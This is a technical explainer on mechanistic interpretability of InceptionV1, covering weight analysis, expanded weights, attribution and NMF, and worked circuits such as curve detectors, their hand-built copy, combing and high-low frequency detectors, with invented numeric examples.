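The curve neuron 3b:379 computes a 5×5 convolution over the 256 neurons of mixed3a, which gives it 6,400 weights. To decide where to look first, the Distill researchers reduced the 25 weights from each upstream neuron to a single number, their L2 norm:

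```
‖W(i→j)‖ = √( Σ_d W(d, i→j)² )
```

Because the formula squares each weight before adding, inhibition counts as much as excitation. This matters when an upstream neuron does both. Here is an invented 3×3 map of the weights from a neuron that detects arcs bulging upwards:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| **Middle** | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| **Bottom** | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

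The nine weights add up to only 0.3, so a ranking by their sum would put this neuron near the bottom. Their L2 norm is 1.49, which better reflects how much the neuron can affect the target.

Each weight's position in the grid shows where the upstream feature must appear, relative to the target neuron, for that weight to apply. In this map, an upward-bulging arc excites the target if it lies above the centre and inhibits it if it lies below, so the target might detect something with a rounded top. The same nine weights would suggest something different if the upstream neuron detected fur.

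The group mostly used feature visualizations as names for neurons. In his 2020 talk, Olah compared them to variable names in a program, and argued that a picture is more informative than "4b:409" and easier to remember. With pictures, a reader can take in a diagram of a dozen neurons, which would be hard with numbers. The Distill researchers didn't claim that a picture captures everything a neuron does. Voss and colleagues often laid out the maps from several upstream neurons side by side, and when two families interacted, they drew a grid with a map for every pair of neurons.

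Researchers can also divide the same weights by position in the filter, instead of drawing one map for each upstream neuron. They collect the weights from all upstream neurons at one position and optimize an image for that combination. Repeating this gives one picture for each position, showing what the weights there respond to collectively. For a car neuron, Voss and colleagues got pictures of windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. This gives a quick overview, but it fails where the weights at one position respond to several very different things, because a single picture can't show them all.

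A neuron in the pooling branch of an Inception module has only one weight for each upstream neuron, which the Distill diagrams copy to every position in the pooling neighbourhood. The copies correctly show where the upstream feature can have an effect, but they exaggerate the size of that effect. Nine copies of a weight make it look as if nine activations are added together, when the pooling step passes on only the largest.

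Step 6, the downstream check, can change the description of a neuron. The Distill researchers found triangle detectors in mixed3a, built from line detectors in conv2d2. But many of the mixed3b neurons that receive input from them seem to use them simply as detectors of several edges at once, or combine them with many other neurons to detect convex boundaries. "Triangle detector" therefore describes what excites the mixed3a neurons better than it describes their use in the network. What excites the curve detectors matches their use more closely. Olah and colleagues found that the neurons that depend on them, which they called clients, detect things that naturally involve curves, such as circles and spirals.

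### Multiplying through the bottleneck

Many of the neurons discussed so far receive their input through the bottleneck channels of a 3×3 or 5×5 branch. These few channels carry so much information that each one often responds to several unrelated things, so a feature visualization is a poor basis for naming it.

The usual solution is to skip the bottleneck. If V(i→k) is the weight from upstream neuron *i* to bottleneck channel *k*, and U(d, k→j) is the weight from that channel to the target *j* at offset *d*, then the expanded weight from *i* to *j* is

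```
W(d, i→j) = Σ_k V(i→k) · U(d, k→j)
```

Each term is the strength of one path from *i* to *j*, and the sum runs over all the paths. If *i* excites a channel with weight 2 and the channel inhibits *j* with weight −0.5, that path contributes −1. For one neuron in mixed3a's 5×5 branch, the calculation produces 25 weights from each of the 192 upstream neurons, or 4,800 in all. These weights aren't independent, because each is a sum over paths through the same 16 channels.

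The same idea works across two full layers. When both layers' filters are larger than 1×1, the sum also runs over every way of splitting the offset *d* into a step in one layer and a step in the other, so two 3×3 filters combine into a 5×5 map. In practice, the group removed the network's nonlinear operations, or replaced them with the closest linear ones, and used software to calculate the derivative of the target's total with respect to each upstream activation. In a linear network, this derivative is the expanded weight, so researchers don't have to multiply the arrays by hand or find out how an unfamiliar model stores its weights.

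Expanded weights that span several layers tend to form smooth patterns that reminded Voss and colleagues of pictures of electron orbitals. They gave the weights from conv2d1 to 3b:268 as a typical example but didn't know how to interpret the pattern.

#### The cost of ignoring a ReLU

The formula leaves out the ReLU between the two sets of weights. When a channel's total is negative for an image, the ReLU outputs zero, so a path through that channel has no effect, but the expanded weight still includes it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* says that removing the nonlinear operations is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", but argues that the result gives a reasonable idea of what would have happened downstream if the neurons in between had fired.

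How much this matters depends on the circuit. If an intermediate neuron is above zero on nearly every relevant image, its ReLU has little effect and the expanded weight is almost exact. The worst case is a circuit that relies on the ReLU. Voss and colleagues gave the example of 3b:345, a neuron that detects boundaries between objects. One of its cues is a change between fine texture and a smooth area, in either direction. It gets this cue from mixed3a neurons that each detect only one direction.

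A simplified example with invented weights shows the problem. Neuron P has a weight of +1 from fine texture on the left and −1 from fine texture on the right. Neuron Q has the opposite weights, and the boundary detector adds P and Q.

| Fine texture | P after ReLU | Q after ReLU | Boundary detector | Same sum without the ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
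| Both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real circuit fires when the texture differs between the two sides, in either direction. But the expanded weights are zero on both sides, so texture appears to have no influence. Voss and colleagues saw this with conv2d2 neuron 89, which strongly affects the detectors that feed 3b:345 but seems to have almost no connection to 3b:345 itself when they expand the weights.

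They mentioned several remedies. Researchers can calculate the derivative on a particular image while keeping the ReLUs, so that only active paths count. They can search for the strongest excitation that one neuron could produce in another. They can also collect derivatives over many images and sort them into a few typical cases. For 3b:345, this should separate the two directions. The simplest precaution is to trace one layer at a time and use expanded weights only for the bottleneck, though even there the approximation ignores one ReLU.

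### Attribution on a single image

Weights describe the connections that exist for every image. To find out which ones mattered on a particular image, researchers use attribution. The target's total before its ReLU is a sum, so it splits into one contribution from each upstream neuron at each offset:

```
contribution(d, i) = W(d, i→j) · a_i(x + d)
```

Researchers disagree about how best to attribute a network's final decision to its inputs, because many nonlinear steps lie between them. There is much less room for disagreement about a single linear step, because the contributions of its inputs and the bias add up exactly to its output.

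In the following example, which is invented, a neuron has a bias of −10 and three upstream neurons, each with a single weight.

| Upstream neuron | Weight | Activation, image 1 | Contribution, image 1 | Activation, image 2 | Contribution, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | 5 | +4.5 | 50 | +45 |
| B | +0.4 | 60 | +24 | 5 | +2 |
| C | −0.5 | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with bias | | | 14.5 | | 37 |

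Neuron A has the largest weight, but on image 1 it contributes less than a fifth as much as B. The target would still fire without A, because the total would be 10, but removing B would lower the total to −9.5 and silence the target. On image 2 the ranking by weight is correct. If B typically fires ten times as strongly as A, image 1 is the normal case and the ranking by weight is misleading about the whole circuit. Researchers can check for this by comparing the weights with attributions on a range of images.

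A later paper, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, cautions that two components can have a large weight between them even though they never interact on real data. In a vision model, attribution would reveal such a weight because its contribution would stay at or near zero on every image.

A neuron may fire because its inhibitors are inactive, but attribution also misses this effect, since an inactive neuron always has a contribution of zero. In the example, the target fires as strongly as it does for image 2 partly because C is off, but a list of contributions alone would not show that C matters.

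For 3b:379, the Distill researchers calculated the contributions of all the mixed3a neurons on a photograph, took their absolute values so that inhibiting features would show up too, and optimized an image for the result. The images made this way traced curved edges in photographs of clocks. 3b:379 has a bottleneck in its branch, so the researchers' description of its total as a linear function of mixed3a is true only of the expanded weights. An exact version would leave out the bottleneck channels that are at zero on that photograph. Leaving them out probably makes little difference to a picture of a whole curve, but it could matter for claims about a single neuron's contribution.

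### A catalogue of neuron families

Tracing is much quicker if the upstream neurons already have names. The Distill group's catalogue names the neurons in the first five layers. The researchers assigned each neuron to a family by looking at its feature visualization, its dataset photographs, its weights from the previous layer and how the next layer used it.

The families become more varied in deeper layers. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article about the catalogue, 85% of the neurons in conv2d0 are edge detectors or colour-contrast detectors. These detectors are messier than those in other networks. The Distill researchers guessed that this was because the training signal hadn't reached the earliest layer very well, since InceptionV1 predates some techniques that make deep networks easier to train. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the neurons detect lines. By mixed3b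 there are more than a dozen categories, including detectors of parted fur and crude detectors of very small heads.

The neurons of mixed3b were also the hardest to sort. Some seem to be an early step toward detecting an animal's body part, but still respond to many other things. They are too complicated to describe as lines and colours and not specific enough to name after an object.

The researchers regarded many of the families as categories of convenience, but they defended the grouping by noting that Mendeleev arranged the chemical elements into a table before anyone could explain the arrangement, and that biologists classified species before the theory of evolution. They left open whether the families reflect real clusters of features or only a scheme that people find helpful.

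Comparing the curve family to Mendeleev's table is a little generous, because his table predicted elements that nobody had yet found. But the curve family allows a similar test, since its members should cover every orientation and a gap suggests that something is missing. Gorton (2024) found more curve features in InceptionV1 that don't show up when researchers look at one neuron at a time. This supports the idea that curves form a real family, but also means that a family made up only of neurons can be incomplete.

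Explaining a mixed3b neuron as a combination of mixed3a neurons relies on the catalogue's names for the mixed3a neurons. If a poor category gives one of them the wrong name, the explanation can be wrong too, yet look just as tidy. The catalogue's diagrams offer some protection against selective reading. For each neuron, a reader can open the 50 strongest connections from the layer before and the 50 strongest to the layer after, and check whether the published circuit left out any that don't fit the explanation.

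### Deciding where the circuit stops

Every neuron in one layer can in principle connect to every neuron in the next, so researchers have to decide where a circuit ends. The easiest way to do this is by grouping neurons into families. A curve neuron may have large weights from ten early curve detectors, each with its own map. If the maps are rotated copies of one another, one sentence can describe all ten, and the researcher can treat the family as one part of the circuit. Researchers can also rank neurons by their connections to a family. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranks downstream neurons by the L2 norm of their weights from the whole family, which picks out neurons that depend on several of its members.

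When there is no convenient family, researchers can let an algorithm group the upstream neurons. The Distill group favoured one-sided non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates the weights by a few factors:

```
W(d, i→j) ≈ Σ_f S_f(d, j) · C_f(i),   where C_f(i) ≥ 0
```

Each factor *f* has two parts. C_f lists how much of each upstream neuron to include, and S_f maps where that mixture excites or inhibits each target. The method is one-sided because only C_f has to be non-negative, so a factor groups neurons that act in similar ways and never subtracts one from another. Since C_f describes a combination of neurons in one layer, researchers can make a feature visualization of that combination and use the image as its label.

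At best, a few factors can replace hundreds of neurons. Voss and colleagues described six neurons in mixed3a largely with two factors, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas, which the neurons combine in different spatial patterns. InceptionV1's bottleneck may have helped, because it already forces the weights into a similar form. But *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar factors in networks without one, so the bottleneck can't be the whole explanation.

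NMF also gives a quick first look at unfamiliar weights. A researcher can reduce the weights to three factors, colour them red, green and blue, and draw all of a neuron's input weights as one small image. The image shows whether the weights have any spatial organization, though it doesn't explain what the neuron does. For instance, this method revealed horizontal bands in the weights of InceptionV1's last convolutional layers. Voss and colleagues also found these bands in other networks that average over all positions at the end.

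Factors have drawbacks as parts of an explanation. One factor can mix detectors that should be kept separate. For a boundary detector, basic NMF puts the detectors for both directions of texture change into the same factor, because they affect the target neuron in the same way. The network also applies its ReLU to each neuron separately, not to the mixture, so a factor's activation can't be treated like a neuron's. And if each target has its own factors, it is hard to combine the explanations of several neurons into an account of the whole layer.

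#### The long tail

Whether researchers use neurons, families or factors, some connections are too small to be worth drawing, and researchers have no agreed cut-off. Published diagrams usually show a few of the strongest inputs, which the text describes as the main explanation. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. In more recent methods, an algorithm chooses which connections to keep, as in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022).

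Many small weights can together contribute more than a few large ones, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a target neuron has 256 upstream neurons with one weight each. Ten weights are 1.0 and the other 246 are 0.1. The ten large weights account for 80% of the sum of squares. But if every upstream neuron fires at 1 and all the weights are positive, the large weights contribute 10 to the total and the small ones contribute 24.6. If the small weights are positive or negative at random, they mostly cancel, and their combined effect is typically around 1.6 in either direction.

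So the size of each small weight matters less than whether many of them push the neuron in the same direction on the same images, which a ranking by L2 norm doesn't show. Voss and colleagues said they didn't know how much of a network's behavior the small weights explain. They thought it might be a lot, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things suggest that a network can spread a feature thinly across many neurons. They thought studying networks trained to have few connections might help, but considered it speculative whether the findings would apply to ordinary networks.

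The tail matters less for a modest claim. If the large weights form an orderly pattern that would detect curves, it is reasonable to say that the network has a mechanism for detecting curves. Saying that this mechanism accounts for most of what the neuron does requires further evidence, and saying that the neuron does nothing else requires even more.

### Two circuits to practise on

#### A detector of missing colour

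Some neurons in mixed3a respond to black-and-white areas. Before this layer, the network's colour neurons mostly compare a colour with its near opposite, such as blue with yellow. From mixed3a onwards, many compare a colour with the absence of colour.

Ranking the inputs of a black-and-white detector brings up a list of conv2d2 neurons that respond to various colours, and almost all the large weights are negative. The Distill researchers summarized the computation as roughly

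```
NOT( colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ... )
```

The network has no separate operation for NOT or OR, but a weighted sum and a ReLU can come close:

```
a = ReLU( b − w₁·colour₁ − w₂·colour₂ − ... )
```

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *b* is 5 and every *w* is 1. With no colour present, the detector fires at 5. If any one colour neuron reaches 5, the detector is silent. The circuit follows this rule only roughly, because it adds up evidence of colour. One colour neuron at 3 only reduces the output to 2, while two at 3 shut it off.

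The large negative weights can't be the whole mechanism, since they never make the neuron fire. Either the bias or a collection of smaller positive weights has to lift the total above zero on a grey image. Attribution is also least informative for this kind of neuron. When the image is grey, the colour neurons are inactive and contribute zero, even though their inactivity is the reason the detector fires.

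One layer up, 3b:208 detects a black-and-white centre. Its five strongest inputs from mixed3a all compare black and white with colour, but each has its own spatial arrangement, and it isn't immediately clear how to combine their maps into a simple description. *Visualizing Weights* uses expanded weights to skip mixed3a and connect 3b:208 directly to the colour neurons of conv2d2. The 18 largest expanded weights show that colour in the centre inhibits the neuron. This method failed for the boundary detector because the paths to it cancel, but it works here because the paths from a colour neuron to 3b:208 reinforce one another where it matters.

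The Distill researchers pointed out that such neurons might help an image classifier because greyscale photographs may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. A later neuron responds to black-and-white portraits. This makes it plausible that the detector is useful, but doesn't show that training produced it for this purpose.

#### A small circle from small curves

Mixed3a also contains detectors of small circles and eyes. One of the circle detectors gets its strongest inputs from early curve detectors and a more primitive circle detector, all in conv2d2.

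The weight maps of a circle detector should match the shape of a circle. The top of a circle is an arc that bulges upwards, so a neuron that detects such arcs should excite the circle detector from above the centre, as in the invented map earlier. A neuron that detects arcs bulging to the right should excite it from the right, and so on around the circle. If the curve neurons had the same weights in every position, the neuron they excite would respond to any jumble of arcs, so it would be wrong to call it a circle detector.

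A circle detector of this kind can fire for an incomplete circle. Suppose each of four arcs in the right place contributes 3 and the bias is −5. With one arc, the total is −2 and the neuron doesn't fire. Two arcs give an output of 1, three give 4 and all four give 7. The Distill researchers saw similar behaviour one layer earlier, where shape detectors in conv2d2 still fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shapes. Weak activations for broken or partial circles are therefore expected from this circuit, and don't by themselves show that the neuron has a second function.

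The early curves are the next neurons to trace. Their visualizations show short edge segments arranged along an arc, and their 3×3 weights from conv2d1 place edge detectors of slightly different orientations next to one another. Those edge detectors combine neurons of conv2d0, whose weights apply directly to the pixels, so the trace ends there, four steps below the circle. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b lie one layer higher, and the Distill researchers traced their weights through the same layers in far more detail.

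## The curve detectors: from weights to a hand-built copy

The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels, which are hard to tell from straight lines in a small window. Such an arc bends away from a straight line by less than one pixel over the 19 pixels that a conv2d2 neuron covers, by nearly 8 over the 59 pixels that a mixed3a neuron can cover, and by about 21 over the 91 pixels that a mixed3b neuron can cover. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how InceptionV1 builds detectors for these curves over several layers, then used their explanation to make their own.

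### From edges to early curves

The chain starts in conv2d0 with Gabor filters, which respond to edges at one angle and have weights that form a few parallel stripes. If an edge shifts so that its light part falls on a filter's negative stripes, that filter doesn't fire, but the network usually has a second filter with the same stripes and opposite signs that does. Conv2d1 neurons combine such pairs, as in the earlier example with horizontal edges, so they respond to the edge in either position.

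Because conv2d1 has only 1×1 filters, conv2d2 is the first layer that can combine these edge neurons across neighbouring positions. Some of its neurons respond more strongly to one long line than to a set of stripes. The Distill researchers also found two kinds of curve neuron there. Concentric-curve neurons respond most strongly to several nested arcs facing the same way, with increasing radii. Combed-edge neurons respond most strongly to a long line with shorter lines sticking out at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers counted combed-edge neurons as curve detectors because they also respond to curves.

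Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, showed that the line detectors also receive input from colour-contrast neurons. A change of colour from one side of the line to the other excites the detector, whatever the two hues are, and a change of colour along the line inhibits it. This may partly explain why the finished curve detectors prefer a curve with different colours on its two sides, a preference that Olah and colleagues noted.

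By mixed3a the network has early curve detectors that no longer need nested arcs. They resemble the finished ones in mixed3b, except that they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which the Distill researchers called an echo. This echo is unsurprising, because two arcs with a radius of 60 pixels that share end points and bulge in opposite directions are never more than about 1.5 pixels apart within the receptive field of a conv2d2 neuron. The neurons that feed the early curve detectors therefore get very little information about which way a large curve faces.

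### Reading the 5×5 weights

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from early curve and line detectors. Olah and colleagues looked first at the weights from one early curve detector to one finished detector with the same orientation. These weights form a 5×5 grid. The strong positive weights trace the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The finished detector therefore responds to a smaller arc running in the same direction at each point along its preferred curve. The researchers called this arc a tangent curve.

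Early detectors that face the opposite way have negative weights at every point along the curve. Those that are slightly rotated from the finished detector have positive weights, but the weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two match better. In simplified form, one formula covers all three cases:

```
W(d, φ→θ) ≈ A_θ(d) · f( φ − τ_θ(d) )
```

Here θ is the orientation of the finished detector and φ is the orientation of the early one. A_θ(d) is large if the offset *d* lies on the preferred curve and near zero elsewhere. τ_θ(d) is the direction the curve faces at that point. The function *f* is positive for small angles and negative for large ones.

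Suppose a finished detector responds to an arc that bulges straight up, a direction defined here as 0 degrees. Near its right end the arc faces slightly to the right, say at 15 degrees, and near its left end it faces −15 degrees. An early detector with an orientation of 15 degrees matches the arc exactly on the right, but is 15 degrees off at the top and 30 degrees off on the left, so its weights to the finished detector should be strongest on the right. An early detector at 180 degrees is at least 165 degrees off everywhere, so it inhibits the finished detector along the whole arc.

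If both detectors turn by the same angle, the grid of weights turns with them. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues showed this for four orientations, 90 degrees apart. Each early detector excited the finished detector with the same orientation and inhibited the others. They chose these neurons for their clean weights and evenly spaced orientations, so the display shows an unusually tidy version of the circuit. But they reported the tangent pattern for every pair with similar orientations. All these grids show expanded weights, which leave out one ReLU.

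### Why radius matters little and the echo disappears

This wiring tolerates a range of radii because nearby early detectors with similar orientations all contribute. Positions in the mixed3a grid are 8 pixels apart, so the outermost column of a 5×5 filter lies 16 pixels from its centre. There, a curve with a radius of 60 pixels has turned about 15 degrees from its direction at the top. A curve with half the radius has turned about 32 degrees, and one with twice the radius about 8. An early detector matched to the 60-pixel curve is therefore at most 17 degrees off for the other two, and it still fires. The tighter curve also excites early detectors of neighbouring orientations, which have positive weights too.

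The Distill researchers thought that the concentric-curve neurons in conv2d2 also contribute to this tolerance, because those neurons already respond to several radii at once. The two explanations are compatible, but the weight diagrams alone don't show how much each one matters.

Inhibition from opposing curves can explain why the echo disappears. In the invented example below, U is an early detector for arcs bulging upwards and D is one for arcs bulging downwards. Each also fires for the other's arc, at 30% of its normal strength. The last two columns compare two possible inputs to an upward-curve detector at one position.

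| Curve in the image | U | D | Input from U alone | Input from U minus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, bulging up | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Faint, bulging up | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Strong, bulging down | 3 | 10 | 3 | −7 |

With U alone, a faint curve of the right kind and a strong curve of the wrong kind give the same input, so no bias could separate them. Subtracting D separates them easily and reduces the input from the faint curve only slightly. This fits the earlier finding that opposing curves push 3b:379 further below zero than anything else. Someone could test this explanation by setting the weights from opposing early curves to zero, which should bring back some of the echo in mixed3b.

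### Writing the algorithm down

The researchers' conjecture is short enough to set out as a recipe for choosing weights. In outline:

```
conv2d0:  make striped edge filters at every orientation, in pairs with opposite signs
conv2d1:  add the two members of each pair
conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b:
    for each line or curve neuron, lay its shape over the filter
        on the shape:   positive weights from earlier neurons that run along it
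                        negative weights from earlier neurons that oppose it
        off the shape:  weights near zero
    repeat for every orientation
```

Much the same rule applies when the network uses the curves. Curve detectors arranged around a point excite a circle detector, as in the small-circle circuit. If the arcs face away from the middle, they excite what the researchers called an evolute detector. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues found these patterns at larger sizes too. The medium curves of mixed3a form an evolute in mixed3b, and the large curves of mixed3b form both shapes in mixed4a.

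The recipe omits colour and texture, although the shape neurons in the real network take in more of this information with each layer. It also omits the many small weights whose role nobody had explained. If these omissions matter, a network built from the recipe alone might not detect curves at all.

### Setting the weights by hand

The researchers built a copy of the curve detectors by hand, and one of them set the weights without looking at those of InceptionV1. They called it a clean-room reimplementation, a software term for rewriting a product from its specification without consulting the original code. Olah made the first version and Cammarata extended it for the article, which describes the result as an "artificial artificial neural network".

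The copy has hundreds of neurons over five layers and around 50,000 parameters. In his 2020 talk, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights. A short program can do this because most of the weights are rotated copies of one another. This is an example of equivariance, in which rotating the image has the same effect as swapping the neurons within a family. The researchers didn't train the copy on any photographs. Olah presented it, along with experiments that edit circuits to change a model's behaviour, as evidence that the group wasn't fooling itself.

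The researchers then drew curves with a range of radii and orientations and compared how the artificial and original detectors responded. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones". Olah and colleagues had earlier written that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors. Neither description goes as far as calling the two equivalent.

The main known difference is that the natural detectors are robust to colours and textures and the copy is not. A circuit that leaves out colour might miss a curve where a red area meets an equally bright green one, because there is no edge in brightness for it to detect. The natural network has colour-contrast neurons that help in such cases.

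This limits what we can conclude from the match on drawn curves, because a clean arc on a plain background is easy to detect, and programmers could do it in many ways. Detecting curves across ordinary photographs, with their shadows, fur and clutter, is much harder, and the Distill researchers called it an arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision. The copy therefore reproduces the geometry of the natural detectors more convincingly than their usefulness.

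A harder trial is to put the artificial detectors in place of the natural ones and see how well the whole classifier works. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, includes the questions of how well people can hand-code curve detectors, whether they can add colour, and how much performance they can recover. Accuracy with the copy installed would be difficult to interpret on its own. Mixed3b has 480 neurons, and the classifier might lose very little if ten of them simply stopped working. The relevant figure is the share of the loss that the copy makes good:

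```
recovery = (accuracy with copy − accuracy without curve detectors)
           / (accuracy of intact network − accuracy without curve detectors)
```

Suppose the intact network scores 70%, the network without curve detectors 68%, and the network with the copy 69%. The copy has recovered only half of what the curve detectors contributed, even though the network's score is within one point of the intact network's. A low score wouldn't necessarily refute the curve algorithm. The later layers learned to use activations of a particular size, so a copy that responded to the right curves at the wrong strength could do badly until its output was rescaled.

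### What the copy adds to the weights

The neuron also has many small weights, so the large ones may not explain it. The hand-built copy is good evidence against a strong version of this doubt, that the large weights could not detect curves on their own. It has the same pattern without the unexplained small weights and still detects curves, at least in simple drawings.

The copy can't establish that InceptionV1 detects curves this way, because different mechanisms can produce similar responses. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and pass information between them by a mechanism called attention. The researchers drew images with a curve in every patch, varied the angle and curvature, and plotted each feature's highest activation at each angle. These networks don't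 have InceptionV1's stack of sliding 3×3 and 5×5 filters, so a similar plot doesn't imply the same wiring. Plotting only the maximum also hides how the response changes with curvature. The comparison in *Curve Circuits* is more demanding because it covers radius as well as orientation, but it still compares only responses.

InceptionV1's large weights follow the tangent pattern, and the hand-built copy shows that a network with this pattern detects curves. Together, these findings make a strong case that InceptionV1 contains a working curve-detection algorithm of roughly the kind described. They don't establish how much of a detector's activity on photographs comes from that algorithm, including the part of 3b:379's activation that the hand labels didn't link to curves.

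The clean-room copy may not have been fully independent of the original curve detectors. The author who set the weights had studied the originals for a long time and could have absorbed details missing from the written explanation. The copy is still impressive evidence that at least one person understood the circuit. A better test of the explanation itself would be to give it to a programmer who had never seen the network, then compare that person's curve detectors with the natural ones.

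### Combing

In the optimized images for curve detectors, small lines stick out from the curve at right angles, on both the inside and the outside. The Distill researchers called this effect combing. The curve algorithm doesn't require these lines, but short perpendicular lines do excite the neurons slightly. When the researchers used the detectors to trace curves in photographs, combing added unwanted lines along the edges.

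The combed-edge neurons in conv2d2 are part of the cause, since the network uses them to build later curve detectors. This only moves the question back a layer, to why such neurons exist. The researchers discussed several explanations and didn't think any was clearly ahead:

- Many curved objects have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
- Combing might let the network use curve detectors to help detect fur.
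- A perpendicular line may provide more contrast with the curve than a plain area does. Curves with the wrong orientation inhibit these neurons strongly, so a detector might favour surroundings whose orientation differs sharply from its own.
- Combing may have no use in itself, and may be a side effect of a convenient way to wire the circuit.

A curve detector has to distinguish a curve from a texture of repeated parallel lines, so parallel lines beside the curve should reduce the detector's activation. The simplest way to do this is with a negative weight from neurons that detect parallel lines, but then a very strong line nearby could cancel good evidence for a curve, so it might be better to limit the reduction.

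The network can limit it by using a perpendicular-edge neuron, because edge neurons in conv2d1 receive inhibition from lines at right angles to the ones they prefer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a neuron normally fires at 4 and that a parallel line reduces this by the line's strength, to a minimum of zero. If the curve detector has a weight of +0.5 from this neuron, the input changes as follows.

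| Strength of parallel line | Direct inhibition (weight −0.5) | Perpendicular-edge neuron | Its input to the curve detector | Loss compared with no line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Direct inhibition keeps growing with the strength of the line, while indirect inhibition can lower the detector's activation by at most 2. But the positive weight also means that an actual perpendicular line excites the curve detector. Combing would then be a side effect of capping the inhibition, with no extra neurons needed.

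The first two explanations seem less able to explain combing on their own. Combing also occurs in line detectors and in most other shape detectors built from lines, which wheels and clocks don't obviously explain. The researchers also saw it in models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, so it doesn't depend on the large number of dogs in ImageNet. They mentioned an experiment on a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, where one of the images that excited the neuron most was a circular shape with protruding lines. They regarded this as only weak evidence that combing occurs in brains.

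The contrast and wiring explanations both fit combing in lines, and both could be true. One way to tell them apart would be to edit the circuit so that perpendicular lines no longer excite the curve detectors, while adding a separate capped penalty for parallel lines. If combing is only a side effect, the edited detectors should pick out curves in photographs as well as before. The researchers thought such editing could remove the unwanted lines from their curve tracings. They also wondered whether combing would persist in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail.

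## Two harder examples: frequency boundaries and dog heads

Curve detectors are an easy case in one respect, because most people who think about vision would guess that a network has them. *Visualizing Weights* and the curve articles could therefore give the impression that researchers only understand what they expected to find. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* addresses this concern by describing a family of neurons that nobody on the team had predicted. Olah and colleagues admitted that these neurons confused them at first.

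"Frequency" here means how quickly brightness changes from one place to the next. Fur, gravel and printed text have a high frequency, while a clear sky or an out-of-focus wall has a low one. The fifteen neurons in mixed3a fire where a high-frequency area meets a low-frequency one.

### Testing an unfamiliar feature

Most of the tests were ones that had worked for curves. Every feature visualization showed a busy pattern next to a smooth one, at an angle that differed from neuron to neuron. For 3a:136, the researchers also used the diversity term to generate a varied set of images, and the contrast in frequency appeared in all of them. Other patterns formed along the boundary, but the researchers thought these probably lay outside the area that really affects the neuron, which would allow the diversity term to fill them in.

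Many of the photographs that most strongly activated 3a:136 showed a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the metal lattice of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. The neuron also fired where the brushed metal of an MP3 player met its shiny screen, and for the text of a watermark. The researchers concluded that the neurons respond to the change in frequency, whether or not it marks the edge of an object. They showed only the photographs with the highest activations, so this evidence is weaker than that for the curve neuron 3b:379, which included photographs from a range of activation levels.

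The synthetic test used images with a different frequency on each side, shown at different rotations and with different ratios between the two frequencies. Varying the ratio helped check that the result didn't depend on one arbitrary pattern. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered the full circle.

### Where the direction comes from

None of this explains how the neurons come to prefer a direction. The researchers considered two possibilities. The previous layer might already contain cruder detectors of the same change, each with its own direction, much as early curve detectors feed into the more refined ones. Or the previous layer might detect only fine and smooth texture, with no preferred direction, and the direction might come from how the weights arrange the two textures in space.

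The weights support the second possibility. Most of the large weights from conv2d2 to 3a:110 come from two groups of neurons. One group excites 3a:110 from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the opposite. The researchers found the same two groups, arranged at different angles, upstream of other detectors in the family. One group seemed to respond to fine textures in general and the other to smooth ones.

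The two groups correspond to the high-frequency and low-frequency factors that the researchers got from non-negative matrix factorization. The five largest shares in the high-frequency factor run from 0.93 down to 0.55, so it isn't just one neuron under another name. The spatial maps of the two factors are close to opposites, which means a single map per detector nearly describes both:

```
total_j(x) ≈ b_j + Σ_d S_j(d) · [ H(x + d) − L(x + d) ]
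```

H and L are the activations of the high-frequency and low-frequency factors. S_j(d) is positive where fine texture activates detector *j* and negative where smooth texture does.

A factorization into two parts always returns two parts, so the researchers tested separately what each factor responded to. They drew images with a single frequency and no boundary, and varied the frequency and rotation. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and rotation had little effect on either. The high-frequency factor responds slightly more to bright green and magenta, which may be why those colours appear in the visualizations.

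The weights in each column of a detector's map roughly follow the proportions 1, 2, 1. The researchers noticed that this resembles the Sobel filter, a standard image-processing tool that finds edges by comparing brightness on two sides. A made-up detector with a 3×3 map and a bias of −3 shows what the pattern does. Its weights for S are +1, +2, +1 down the left column, zero in the middle, and −1, −2, −1 down the right. Each factor fires at 1 where its texture is present.

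| Texture under the filter | From the high-frequency factor | From the low-frequency factor | Total with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, smooth right | +4 | +4 | 5 | 5 |
| Fine left, medium right (drives neither factor) | +4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine everywhere | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Smooth everywhere | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Smooth left, fine right | −4 | −4 | −11 | 0 |
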